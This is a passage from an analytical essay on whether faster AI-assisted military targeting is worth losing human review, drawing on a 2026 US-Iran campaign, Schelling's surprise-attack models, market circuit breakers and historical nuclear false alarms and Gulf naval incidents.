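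The result also depends heavily on the type of target. A bunker won't escape during a five-minute review, and a radar that moves once a month on average would do so only about once in 9,000 cases. Assuming that a vehicle may leave at any moment exaggerates the losses from delay, since a crew that has to set up, fire and pack away can't leave after 30 seconds. If every vehicle stays for at least ten minutes after a drone sees it, none will escape during a ten-minute process that includes a review.

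Human delay can also come from the link between person and machine. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND tabletop game between company-sized US and Russian forces. The opponent could easily exploit the weaknesses of remotely operated robot vehicles, more so than those of fully autonomous ones, and players often ended up using the remotely operated vehicles as bait. Crewed vehicles didn't have this handicap either, even though people made the decisions in them too, which suggests that the problem was remote control rather than human judgement. The rules included jamming, which can cut off a distant operator but not a driver.

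### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large campaign in which American staffs relied on this kind of software throughout. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that US forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). That averages about 340 targets a day, but US forces struck about 1,000 on the first day, when a strike also killed more than 170 people at a school in Minab.

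The pace fell as the campaign went on. On 11 March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, gave a running total of 5,500 targets in a video cited by CSET, the Georgetown research centre. That is about 460 a day for the first 12 days. The remaining 7,500 took 26 days, or fewer than 290 a day. If decision speed had limited the campaign, the pace should have held steady or risen as staffs got used to the software. More likely, planners worked through the targets they had prepared before the war and then had to find new ones.

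The supply of weapons was also a limit. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank whose analysts consider the war a mistake, reports that more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles were fired, roughly ten years' purchases at the usual rate, along with about half the stock of long-range stealth cruise missiles. The munitions used in the first two days cost $5.6 billion. Finding targets faster with software also depletes the stock sooner, and replacing the Tomahawks will take at least three years.

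Probasco's comparison of 20 staff with the Iraq war's 2,000 comes from Army exercises held before the Iran campaign, though press reports, including one by Tech Brew, often apply it to that campaign. Soldiers in those exercises fired live rounds at practice targets, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The Army did become much faster in the exercises, and an officer told the trade outlet C4ISRNET in 2024 that handing over a target took less than a minute. But none of this measures how many people chose targets in Iran or how long they took over each one.

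The Pentagon's published usage figures don't measure how much quicker decision-making helps in battle. Classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next, and at one point the department's users went through about 20 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process) in a day. This shows that staffs found the software useful, but they could have used those tokens for summaries and slides.

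The strike totals allow a rough estimate of how much work human review would have required. Five minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets comes to 83 hours, which 11 reviewers could cover in eight-hour shifts. An average day would have needed four reviewers. Giving every target on the first day a full hour would have taken 125 people, far fewer than the 2,000 of 2003. So review need not reduce the number of strikes in a day if a force trains enough reviewers and targets don't all arrive at once. Review would still delay each strike, but that matters only for targets that move.

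### What the speed bought

Speed should have mattered most against Iran's mobile missile launchers. Yet Stimson, drawing on press reports of classified US assessments, says that Iran kept about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and of its prewar missiles, and regained access to about 90 percent of its underground storage and launch sites. Hegseth had declared Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come", but by some US estimates Iran could restore its drone attacks in as little as six months.

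This may have had little to do with decision speed. Deciding faster doesn't help against a launcher inside a mountain that no one has detected. Suppose sensors find 30 percent of launchers and the exponential model holds. Cutting the delay from ten minutes to two would raise the share destroyed from 18 percent to 27 percent. Finding twice as many launchers with the same ten-minute delay would raise it to 36 percent. Once a force's process is reasonably quick, better detection or a bomb that reaches further underground can be worth more than cutting the last few minutes.

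The campaign did much better against ships. Cooper told Congress that US attacks destroyed 161 vessels and 90 percent of a stock of around 8,000 mines. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the share of mines destroyed at more than 95 percent, according to Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026). But the Revolutionary Guards still had half their small attack boats, and between 200 and 800 mines probably survived, depending on whose figures one uses. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil, and the United States then had to make reopening it a war aim.

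The Strait of Hormuz was still in dispute nine months after the first strikes. The two governments signed a memorandum in June that was supposed to end the war. But on 23 November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled, with both sides still exchanging strikes and the United States blockading Iranian ports. Iran ordered the strait closed further a day later, according to Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026).

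Faster targeting can't make up for a poor choice of what to attack or why. US officials reportedly underestimated how willing and able Iran was to close the strait. They made that mistake before the war, when they had time to think, and approving strikes faster would not have corrected it. A defender of speed could fairly accept this and still argue that the software for choosing targets did its job, and that the failure lay in the war's aims. Thirteen American service members had died by the spring, which is few for a campaign of that size, and more might have died in a slower one.

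Analysts of the war have mostly blamed its strategy. CSIS's *Who Is Winning the Iran War?* describes Iran's forces as badly degraded and its leadership as decimated, but argues that Tehran planned to endure and put pressure on energy markets and American alliances. An article in the online military affairs journal War on the Rocks contrasts Iran's theory of victory with Washington's list of targets. Neither analysis fits Boyd's expectation that an opponent who can't keep up will fall into confusion and collapse. Iran lost its supreme leader on the first day but still carried out its plan, which was simple enough to need few quick decisions.

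An earlier round, in June 2025, had ended much the same way. Israel and Iran fought for 12 days, and American aircraft struck Iran's nuclear sites. Sharifi's *12 Days Of War* reports that both Israel and Iran claimed success and that analysts thought the ceasefire fragile. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. Eight months later the same countries were at war again, partly over that programme.

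The war in Ukraine is a different test because both sides are quick. Drones watch the front line constantly, and either army can often hit a vehicle within minutes of spotting it. This speed has probably helped a smaller army hold off a larger one. But neither side turned it into a decisive breakthrough between 2023 and 2025, in part because soldiers adapted. They dug in, spread out and moved in small groups, which left fewer targets visible, and for less time. In the dwell-time model, that kind of adaptation cancels much of the benefit of speed. If the average vehicle is visible for five minutes instead of 20, a ten-minute process reaches 14 percent of its targets in time instead of 61 percent. To get back to 61 percent, the force has to finish the whole process, including review, in two and a half minutes.

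## How could speed start or widen a war?

When a vehicle drives off during a five-minute review, the attacker loses one target. Skipping reviews can do far more harm if a rival government sees how fast its opponent has become, decides it might not survive the opening minutes of a war, and attacks first. This can happen even if neither side wants a war.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, analysed the danger in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to shoot, and the householder, guessing this, may shoot first.

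### When waiting is the better choice

Let F be what it costs a government to strike first and S what it costs to be struck first. Let p be the chance, in that government's opinion, that its rival will strike. Peace costs nothing. A government that strikes pays F whatever the rival had planned, while one that waits pays S with probability p. Waiting is the better choice while pS is less than F, or

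p < F/S.

Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer from striking first (F) at 40 and the harm from being struck first (S) at 100. F is high because even a successful first strike starts a war, and some enemy forces will survive to reply. The threshold for striking is F/S, or 0.4, so the government should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 40 percent likely. If it moves its missiles from known silos to submarines and S falls to 60, the threshold rises to about 0.67. If the rival does the same, a first strike achieves less, which raises F and the threshold again. If war becomes ten times worse and F and S both grow tenfold, the threshold stays the same.

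Schelling found that between two calculating players, fear doesn't build up in steps as each side worries about the other's worry. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking irrationally, for example because of a mad leader or an accident, and let both players know the figures. In his main example, peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. When both chances were below 50 percent, for example 20 percent each, neither side chose to attack, so fear added nothing to the risk of war. Once either side's chance passed 50 percent, war was certain, because the side less likely to attack irrationally struck in self-defence and the other, foreseeing this, struck too.

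Faster weapons and targeting software mostly raise S, because a rival that can find and hit missiles within minutes will destroy more of them. If a government puts the chance of attack at 35 percent, it waits when S is 110, because its threshold is 36 percent, but strikes when S is 120, because the threshold falls to 33 percent. A rival could therefore speed up its targeting for years without apparent harm before one more modest improvement could start a war.

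### A checkpoint on one side

Suppose two states, A and B, both have F at 40 and S at 100. Each thinks the other is 45 percent likely to attack, so each prefers to strike. A then announces that two officials must review every strike order for half an hour. B worries less about a sudden attack, lowers its estimate to 30 percent and decides to wait.

A's position depends on what B could destroy during that half hour. If A's missiles sit in silos, B could hit many of them while the officials were reading, so A's S might rise from 100 to 160. A sees that B has calmed down and also lowers its estimate to 30 percent, but this isn't enough.

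| State A's position | Cost of being struck first | Threshold | A's estimate of attack | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed missiles, no checkpoint | 100 | 40% | 45% | Strike |
| Exposed missiles, checkpoint | 160 | 25% | 30% | Strike |
| Missiles on submarines, checkpoint | 60 | 67% | 30% | Wait |

B can make the same calculation. If it knows that A's missiles are exposed, it won't stay calm for long, because it will expect A to drop the review or attack early.

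The table leaves out one effect that favours the checkpoint. A strike that has to pass a half-hour review is less likely to surprise anyone, so F rises as well. If F rose from 40 to 60, the exposed state's threshold would be 37.5 percent and A would wait after all. Ideally, then, a government would review its attacks, which makes it less dangerous to its neighbours, but not its replies, because reviewing those makes it easier to hurt. With conventional forces it can come close by exempting only close-in defences from review. Nuclear missiles make this much harder, because the same order can launch a retaliation or a first strike.

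Schelling argued that a side can gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. He compared the rivals to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one so that they can do business. Similarly, a government should want its rival to have good warning sensors and missiles that are hard to destroy. Few armed forces would welcome that advice, and those developing AI to hunt submarines are doing the opposite, since submarines carry some of the missiles that are hardest to destroy.

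The checkpoint in this example works only if B believes in it. Schelling pointed out that much of a warning system's behaviour depends on rules outsiders can't observe, including how long its owner "will wait to be 'sure'". Satellite photographs of silos can't show how long an official will wait.

### Fear that feeds on itself

Fear can still grow in steps if people react from nerves rather than calculation. The householder trembles, the burglar sees it and tightens his grip, and the householder becomes more frightened. Schelling then showed that even a rational government can end up in the same spiral because its warning system makes mistakes.

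A warning system can miss a real attack, or it can mistake birds for a bomber. For a given budget, reducing one error usually increases the other. When a government thinks an attack has become more likely, it reasonably requires less evidence before responding, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. Its rival is then in more danger and lowers its own standard of evidence too.

A simple version shows how much depends on the strength of the reaction. Suppose each side starts with a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis, and adds k points for every point of danger it sees on the other side. The two settle at

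p = 0.02 / (1 − k).

If k is 0.5, the chance on each side is 4 percent. It rises to 20 percent when k is 0.9 and to 40 percent when k is 0.95, the threshold at which the state with F at 40 and S at 100 would rather attack on purpose. Time for review should lower k, because an officer with ten minutes can look for a second source of evidence instead of accepting weaker evidence.

Schelling's model also implies that if two sides are equally trustworthy and must have identical systems, they do best with no warning systems at all, provided that winning by surprise is worth less to them than peace. No government would accept this, and Schelling saw that neither side could verify most such deals. But the model shows that a faster alarm can leave both sides worse off, even if each has good reason to buy one.

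### Machines reacting to machines

The "flash war" argument applies the same spiral to weapons that respond without waiting for people. Two navies might have patrol drones in the same strait. Navy A has set its drones to approach any vessel that follows their mother ship. Navy B's drones treat an approach as harassment and jam the radio link. A's drones treat jamming at close range as the start of an attack and switch on their targeting radar, and B's drones fire when a targeting radar locks on to them. The sequence might take half a minute, without any officer on either side choosing to open fire.

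Each rule is defensible on its own, but the combination causes trouble, and neither navy could test it because neither would show the other its software. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) makes a similar point about the United States and China. Secrecy keeps each side from telling whether the other's autonomous weapons are meant for attack or defence, and engineers often can't trace why their own systems chose an action.

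A human checkpoint in either navy, at any of the four steps, would stop the sequence. The navy that pauses may lose a few drones while its officers decide, but nobody is aboard them, so the loss seems acceptable if it avoids a battle.

Physical limits also make a full-scale flash war less likely than the name suggests. Drones run out of ammunition and ships take hours to arrive, so a clash that starts in seconds would probably end once the weapons nearby were spent. Software attacks on networks are an exception, since code faces neither limit. After a physical clash, two governments would have to decide what to do next, knowing that shots had been fired but not whether anyone had ordered them. That would raise p on both sides. The bigger danger is therefore a short automated fight followed by hurried human decisions.

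Diplomacy needs some of the time that machine speed removes. Schelling described brinkmanship as deliberately creating a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls, so that the opponent gives way to end it. This works only if the opponent has time to comply. He imagined exposing an enemy to a 1 percent risk of disaster for each week that it refused a demand. After ten weeks the total risk is just under 10 percent, and the enemy has had plenty of time to withdraw quietly. If machines created the same risk every minute, the total would reach 45 percent within an hour, before some cabinets could meet.

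Schelling, however, thought an automatic threat could be safer than one that depended on somebody's nerve, because the opponent would gain nothing by testing the threatener's will. Sacks, a US Marine Corps reserve officer, applies this to a blockade by uncrewed ships that will fire on anything that crosses an announced line. If the ships reliably do this and the attacker knows it, the attacker can foresee the result of crossing. Sacks considers this the most stable of the four cases he examines. In the others, the weapons behave unpredictably, the attacker doesn't know what they will do, or both. The argument is convincing for a fixed line that one side can choose not to cross, but much less so for two automated fleets moving around each other, where neither side can tell which movement will cause the other's ships to fire.

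Speed in conventional war can also push governments towards riskier nuclear plans. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, describes the problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Leaders may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they can't make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, perhaps because an early strike has killed them. They might then adopt launch on warning or give others advance authority to fire.

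The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Such a system could make a leader less likely to fire on a doubtful warning, because retaliation would be certain anyway. But it also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that automated launch might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are falling behind their rivals.

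Horowitz doubts that this pressure would be overwhelming. Nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat, including sudden defeat, so faster losses may not change much. He makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command networks, since an attack meant to win the conventional war could also disable the nuclear force.

### What stock exchanges learned about pauses

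Nobody has seen a flash war, so writers often turn to financial markets, where automated systems have reacted to one another at high speed. The standard example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These futures track an index of 500 large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading volume rose. The price fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, hadn't started the crash but had worsened it by taking the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders.

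By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, and a price that low might have attracted buyers anyway. But many individual shares and funds outside the pause kept falling after 2:45, and traders made more than 20,000 deals at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes before. The comparison is rough, because the shares differed from the futures in other ways. Kirilenko and colleagues found the case strong enough to recommend short pauses with coordinated reopenings.

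The crash is better evidence for a pause than for human judgement, because five seconds is too short for anyone to deliberate. The pause seems to have helped by breaking the chain of reactions and giving buyers, many of them also using software, time to place new orders. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory panel to the American regulators thought five seconds had worked well in 2010 but might be too short if major news broke. A military crisis would nearly always involve major news, so a pause that short might not be enough.

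China's experience was worse. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved 5 percent and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before trading stops, and economists call the resulting rush towards the limit the "magnet effect". In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a model in which prices become more volatile as a halt approaches. They found the same pattern in American futures data (from 2013–2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Chen told Vereckey that a limit set too tightly could backfire, especially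 in a volatile market like China's. According to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's BOFIT, the Chinese limits would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer alone.

The circuit breaker probably made that week worse, but it wasn't the only cause. The market was already unsettled because a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. The Chinese regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the halts failed to steady prices and delayed the market's response to news. However, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior*, which used intraday data, found no magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell before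 a halt, between the 5 and 7 percent limits. This doesn't rule out a rush to sell before the first limit.

A military pause could also produce a magnet effect. If two states agree that all automated weapons must stop for 24 hours once a clash has sunk three ships, a navy that has sunk two has a reason to hit its most valuable remaining target next, because nobody can then shoot back for a day. For the same reason, armies have often fought for ground in the last hours before a ceasefire. A checkpoint that applies to every strike avoids this because there is no limit to race towards.

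The comparison with markets fails in several ways, mostly to the disadvantage of states. An exchange can see every order and stop all trading at once. No authority can do the same for two opposing navies, and if one navy pauses alone, its opponent may use the time to reload. CME Group also asked for clear rules on cancelling mistaken trades, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. Most prices were back near their earlier level by 3:08 on the day of the flash crash, but a government that has lost sailors won't calm down in 23 minutes.

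Markets also recover from crashes partly because low prices attract buyers, and a naval battle has no equivalent. On the other hand, leaders in a crisis usually have a strong common interest in avoiding war, while traders have no such interest in avoiding a crash because they can profit from one.

### Does it all depend on the second strike?

Horowitz accepts that AI could make nuclear crises more dangerous, but he thinks many writers assume that states will behave foolishly. He argues that armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. Leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis, so they have little reason to let software choose for them. He admits there is too little evidence to settle the matter, because states have barely begun to put AI into nuclear systems.

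He answers that confidence in a second strike keeps states cautious, while a more vulnerable state, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation tempting. That confidence corresponds to a low S in the first-strike model.

AI might weaken that confidence by making hidden missiles easier to find. Horowitz thinks this will be hard. To disarm a country with mobile launchers, an attacker must track nearly all of them at once and hit them before they move again. Tracking missile submarines would take a huge number of sensors and quiet underwater drones with far better batteries. He concedes that the danger grows if technology advances faster than most experts expect. AI has advanced faster than most experts expected, although better software would not improve the drones' batteries.

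The harder problem for his argument is that a crisis has two sides. The United States might be entirely confident in its submarines and keep its nuclear decisions slow, but still face a rival that has no such confidence and is ready to launch quickly. In Schelling's model, both sides attack once either one passes its threshold. Even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Such fears would be hard to settle because AI capability is harder to count than missiles.

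Horowitz expects the risk to change over time. People first trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. The first stage is the most dangerous, since overconfident officers may accept a false warning that they would once have questioned. In the second, they may ignore a good system that would have exposed a false alarm. This seems a sensible account of one technology, but militaries keep getting new AI systems. An officer could learn how much to trust one model just as the next replaces it, particularly in a department that wants new models in use within 30 days.

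Horowitz's most hopeful point is that faster detection of a launch could give a leader more time to think. Rendall and colleagues note a related view that advanced AI could reduce the misperceptions that lead to war by providing better information and helping to monitor arms agreements, but they also expect it to make deception easier.

Better information should lower p when the rival has no plans to attack. But it can also make a mistaken war more likely, because people are more willing to act on warnings they have reason to believe. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 5 percent chance of a real attack, and that the warning system never misses one but gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the crises where no attack is coming. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is 34 percent. A government with a 40 percent threshold waits, so it never attacks because of a false alarm. If engineers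 halve the false alarm rate to 5 percent, the chance of a real attack after an alarm rises to 51 percent. The government then strikes, and about one crisis in 21 ends in a mistaken war. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent reduces that to about one in 105, which is still more than under the original system, when false alarms led to no wars.

A government with survivable forces that strikes only when the probability of a real attack reaches 67 percent would wait at 51 percent. A government with exposed forces can still reduce its risk of starting a mistaken war if it has time to check. Suppose it consults a second sensor that also has a 5 percent false alarm rate but fails for different reasons, and strikes only if both report an attack. Mistaken wars then fall from one crisis in 21 to about one in 420. If software detects the missiles a few minutes sooner, the government can lower its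 risk this way by using those minutes to check the second sensor, but the risk stays at one in 21 if it uses them to launch earlier.

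## What do past crises and accidents show about haste and delay?

In theory, a government that uses spare minutes to check a second sensor will start fewer wars by mistake. Warning crews have had to choose several times whether to make such a check, but the most famous contrast between haste and delay comes from two crises in which leaders had days to decide.

### July 1914 and October 1962

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary prepared its response in private for almost four weeks. On 23 July, once the French president had ended a visit to his Russian allies, it gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. On 31 July Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising its army. By 4 August five of Europe's great powers were at war. The crisis lasted more than five weeks, but most of that time had passed before other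 governments knew they needed to act.

The most promising way out appeared on 28 July, when Kaiser Wilhelm suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and then stop and negotiate. The British foreign secretary made a similar proposal a day later. But Austria-Hungary declared war on the 28th, even though its army chief couldn't begin an invasion until about 12 August. The haste had no military purpose. The foreign minister wanted to act before other governments stepped in to mediate, as he expected them to.

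Mobilisation timetables then removed other options. Russia's generals told the tsar that mobilising only against Austria-Hungary would wreck the railway schedule for mobilising against Germany as well. He ordered full mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day. Germany planned to beat France before Russia was ready, which meant seizing the Belgian city of Liège within days, so it couldn't mobilise and then wait.

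On 1 August 1914 a message from London led the Kaiser to think that Britain and France might stay out, and he asked to send the whole army east. His chief of staff replied that nobody could improvise such a deployment. After the war, a German railway general argued in a book that he himself could have moved four of the seven western armies east by 15 August. The message turned out to be a misunderstanding, so the option might have come to nothing anyway.

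As the crisis worsened, leaders wrote more and more about time in their messages. They also tended to describe their own governments as having no choice and their rivals as free to stop. If every government believes this, each waits for another to back down.

More time might not have prevented the war. The political scientist Levy concluded that war was already likely by the time of the assassination, given the alliances and what each government wanted. But he also found that leaders had some room to manoeuvre, which shrank as the crisis went on. Time pressure can also affect those who start wars, not only those who receive ultimatums. Paul's *Time Pressure and War Initiation* treats it as a factor in decisions to start wars and opens with the example of George Bush's decision to attack Iraq in January 1991.

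In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Intelligence specialists told President Kennedy that he had about ten days before the missiles could be fired, according to Alexander George's account in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*. One of Kennedy's first decisions was to use that time and not let anyone hurry him.

On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured bombing the missile sites. Over the next five days they worked through the objections, and a naval blockade, which one of them had suggested on the first evening, prevailed. The Air Force admitted that it couldn't promise to destroy every missile. In a television interview in December 1962, Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first day.

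American planners also didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had around 100 short-range nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an invasion. The US government learned this only decades later, so a longer debate wouldn't have revealed it. The blockade was safer partly because it didn't depend on knowing about the warheads.

By 27 October the CIA judged the medium-range missiles ready to fire, so waiting had made bombing them more dangerous than it was on the first day. That same day a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to answer such an attack by bombing the launch site, but Kennedy held off. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval. That evening Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the next morning Khrushchev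 announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. An automatic reply to the loss of the U-2 might have ended the negotiations hours before they succeeded.

The crises of 1914 and 1962 differed in more than time. Two governments did most of the bargaining in 1962, compared with at least five in 1914, and those two knew what nuclear war would mean. Still, Kennedy could tighten, loosen or lift his blockade from one day to the next, while Germany could only carry its war plan forward.

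### What warning crews checked

Nuclear warning crews have minutes instead of days to assess a threat. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre phoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A West Coast radar had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, and had predicted that it would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

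Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Software simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live display. Other command posts received some data straight from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no attack. Officials noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds and judged the attack false in under six minutes, according to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers that includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says this took eight minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, which left without him.

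Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. A faulty chip at NORAD was replacing zeros with twos in its messages. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines. According to Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the error was exposed because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had recognised the mistake within two or three minutes.

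Starting the engines was hasty but sensible, because bombers caught on the ground would be lost and a crew can always switch an engine off. Even so, after the fault recurred three days later, Strategic Air Command added a short human check to this precaution. Under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed before alerting the bombers.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers, who had dealt well with false data, could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had arrived first. Defenders of delay should take this question seriously, because a crew busy explaining a fault might dismiss warnings of real missiles as part of it.

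Another danger was that the precautions might alarm Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders hadn't been told at the time. When journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defence official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

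### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes several more. Satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning, compared with 15 from ground radar (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software. They found nothing wrong, but the visual feed showed no launch, and Petrov reported a false alarm.

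His other reasons were that he thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, knew the system was new and unreliable, and had learned from briefings that an American attack would be massive, while his screens showed five missiles. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that he noted that ground radars had detected nothing. That was weak evidence early on, because radars couldn't detect a missile until it rose above their horizon, about halfway through its flight. Investigators reportedly found that software had misread a satellite signal in difficult lighting.

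Scholars disagree about how close the Petrov false alarm came to causing war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* holds that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had believed the alarm. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks writers have somewhat exaggerated the danger. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov wasn't the only person who could recognise it as false. Even if the General Staff had believed it, the next step was a "preliminary command", which only switched on the channels for sending a launch order. Leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. Chatham House makes the narrower claim that Petrov's report prevented a possible preliminary command.

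Podvig's account of the procedure is convincing, and it makes the case more useful because it shows that the Soviet Union built most of its delay into the procedure, so that the delay didn't depend on one officer's nerve. The Soviet Union could accept the delay because it expected to retaliate even after an attack. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Since 2020, however, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig doesn't know whether the actual procedures have changed, but a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

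On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket launched from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crew, and the rocket was much bigger than any previously launched from the site. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and there is some evidence that officers showed Yeltsin how the briefcase worked a day after the launch. In the usual account, crews tracked the rocket for several minutes until it was clearly not heading for Russia, but nobody has published a reliable record of how long that took. If the notice had reached the radar crew, they would have known what the rocket was before it launched.

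In the two American alarms on NORAD's screens, and probably in Petrov's case too, the decisive evidence came from a source the fault hadn't affected. The checks took between two and eight minutes, and looking longer at the false data on the screen wouldn't have helped.

### Two warships in the Gulf

Unlike the threats in the nuclear cases, the threat to the frigate USS Stark was real. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The captain had known about the jet for nearly an hour. Iraqi pilots regularly flew down the Gulf to attack oil tankers and had never attacked an American warship, so the crew treated this flight as routine. They first radioed the pilot at about the time he fired, and the ship's automatic close-in gun was on standby.

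The Stark is a poor example of review causing deaths, because nobody aboard was deliberating over whether to shoot. The captain had plenty of time to decide whether to switch on the defences, which was the decision that mattered. Petrov and the Stark's crew both thought an attack unlikely, but only Petrov's crew looked for evidence that might have proved them wrong.

After the attack, the Navy reminded its captains that they didn't have to let an enemy fire first. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used, and flew towards the ship on its normal route to Dubai. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of the aircraft as a threat. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

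The Vincennes had a human in the loop. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. But crew members told the captain that the plane was descending and speeding up, although the ship's Aegis computers had recorded it climbing. Most of the radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner's pilots couldn't hear.

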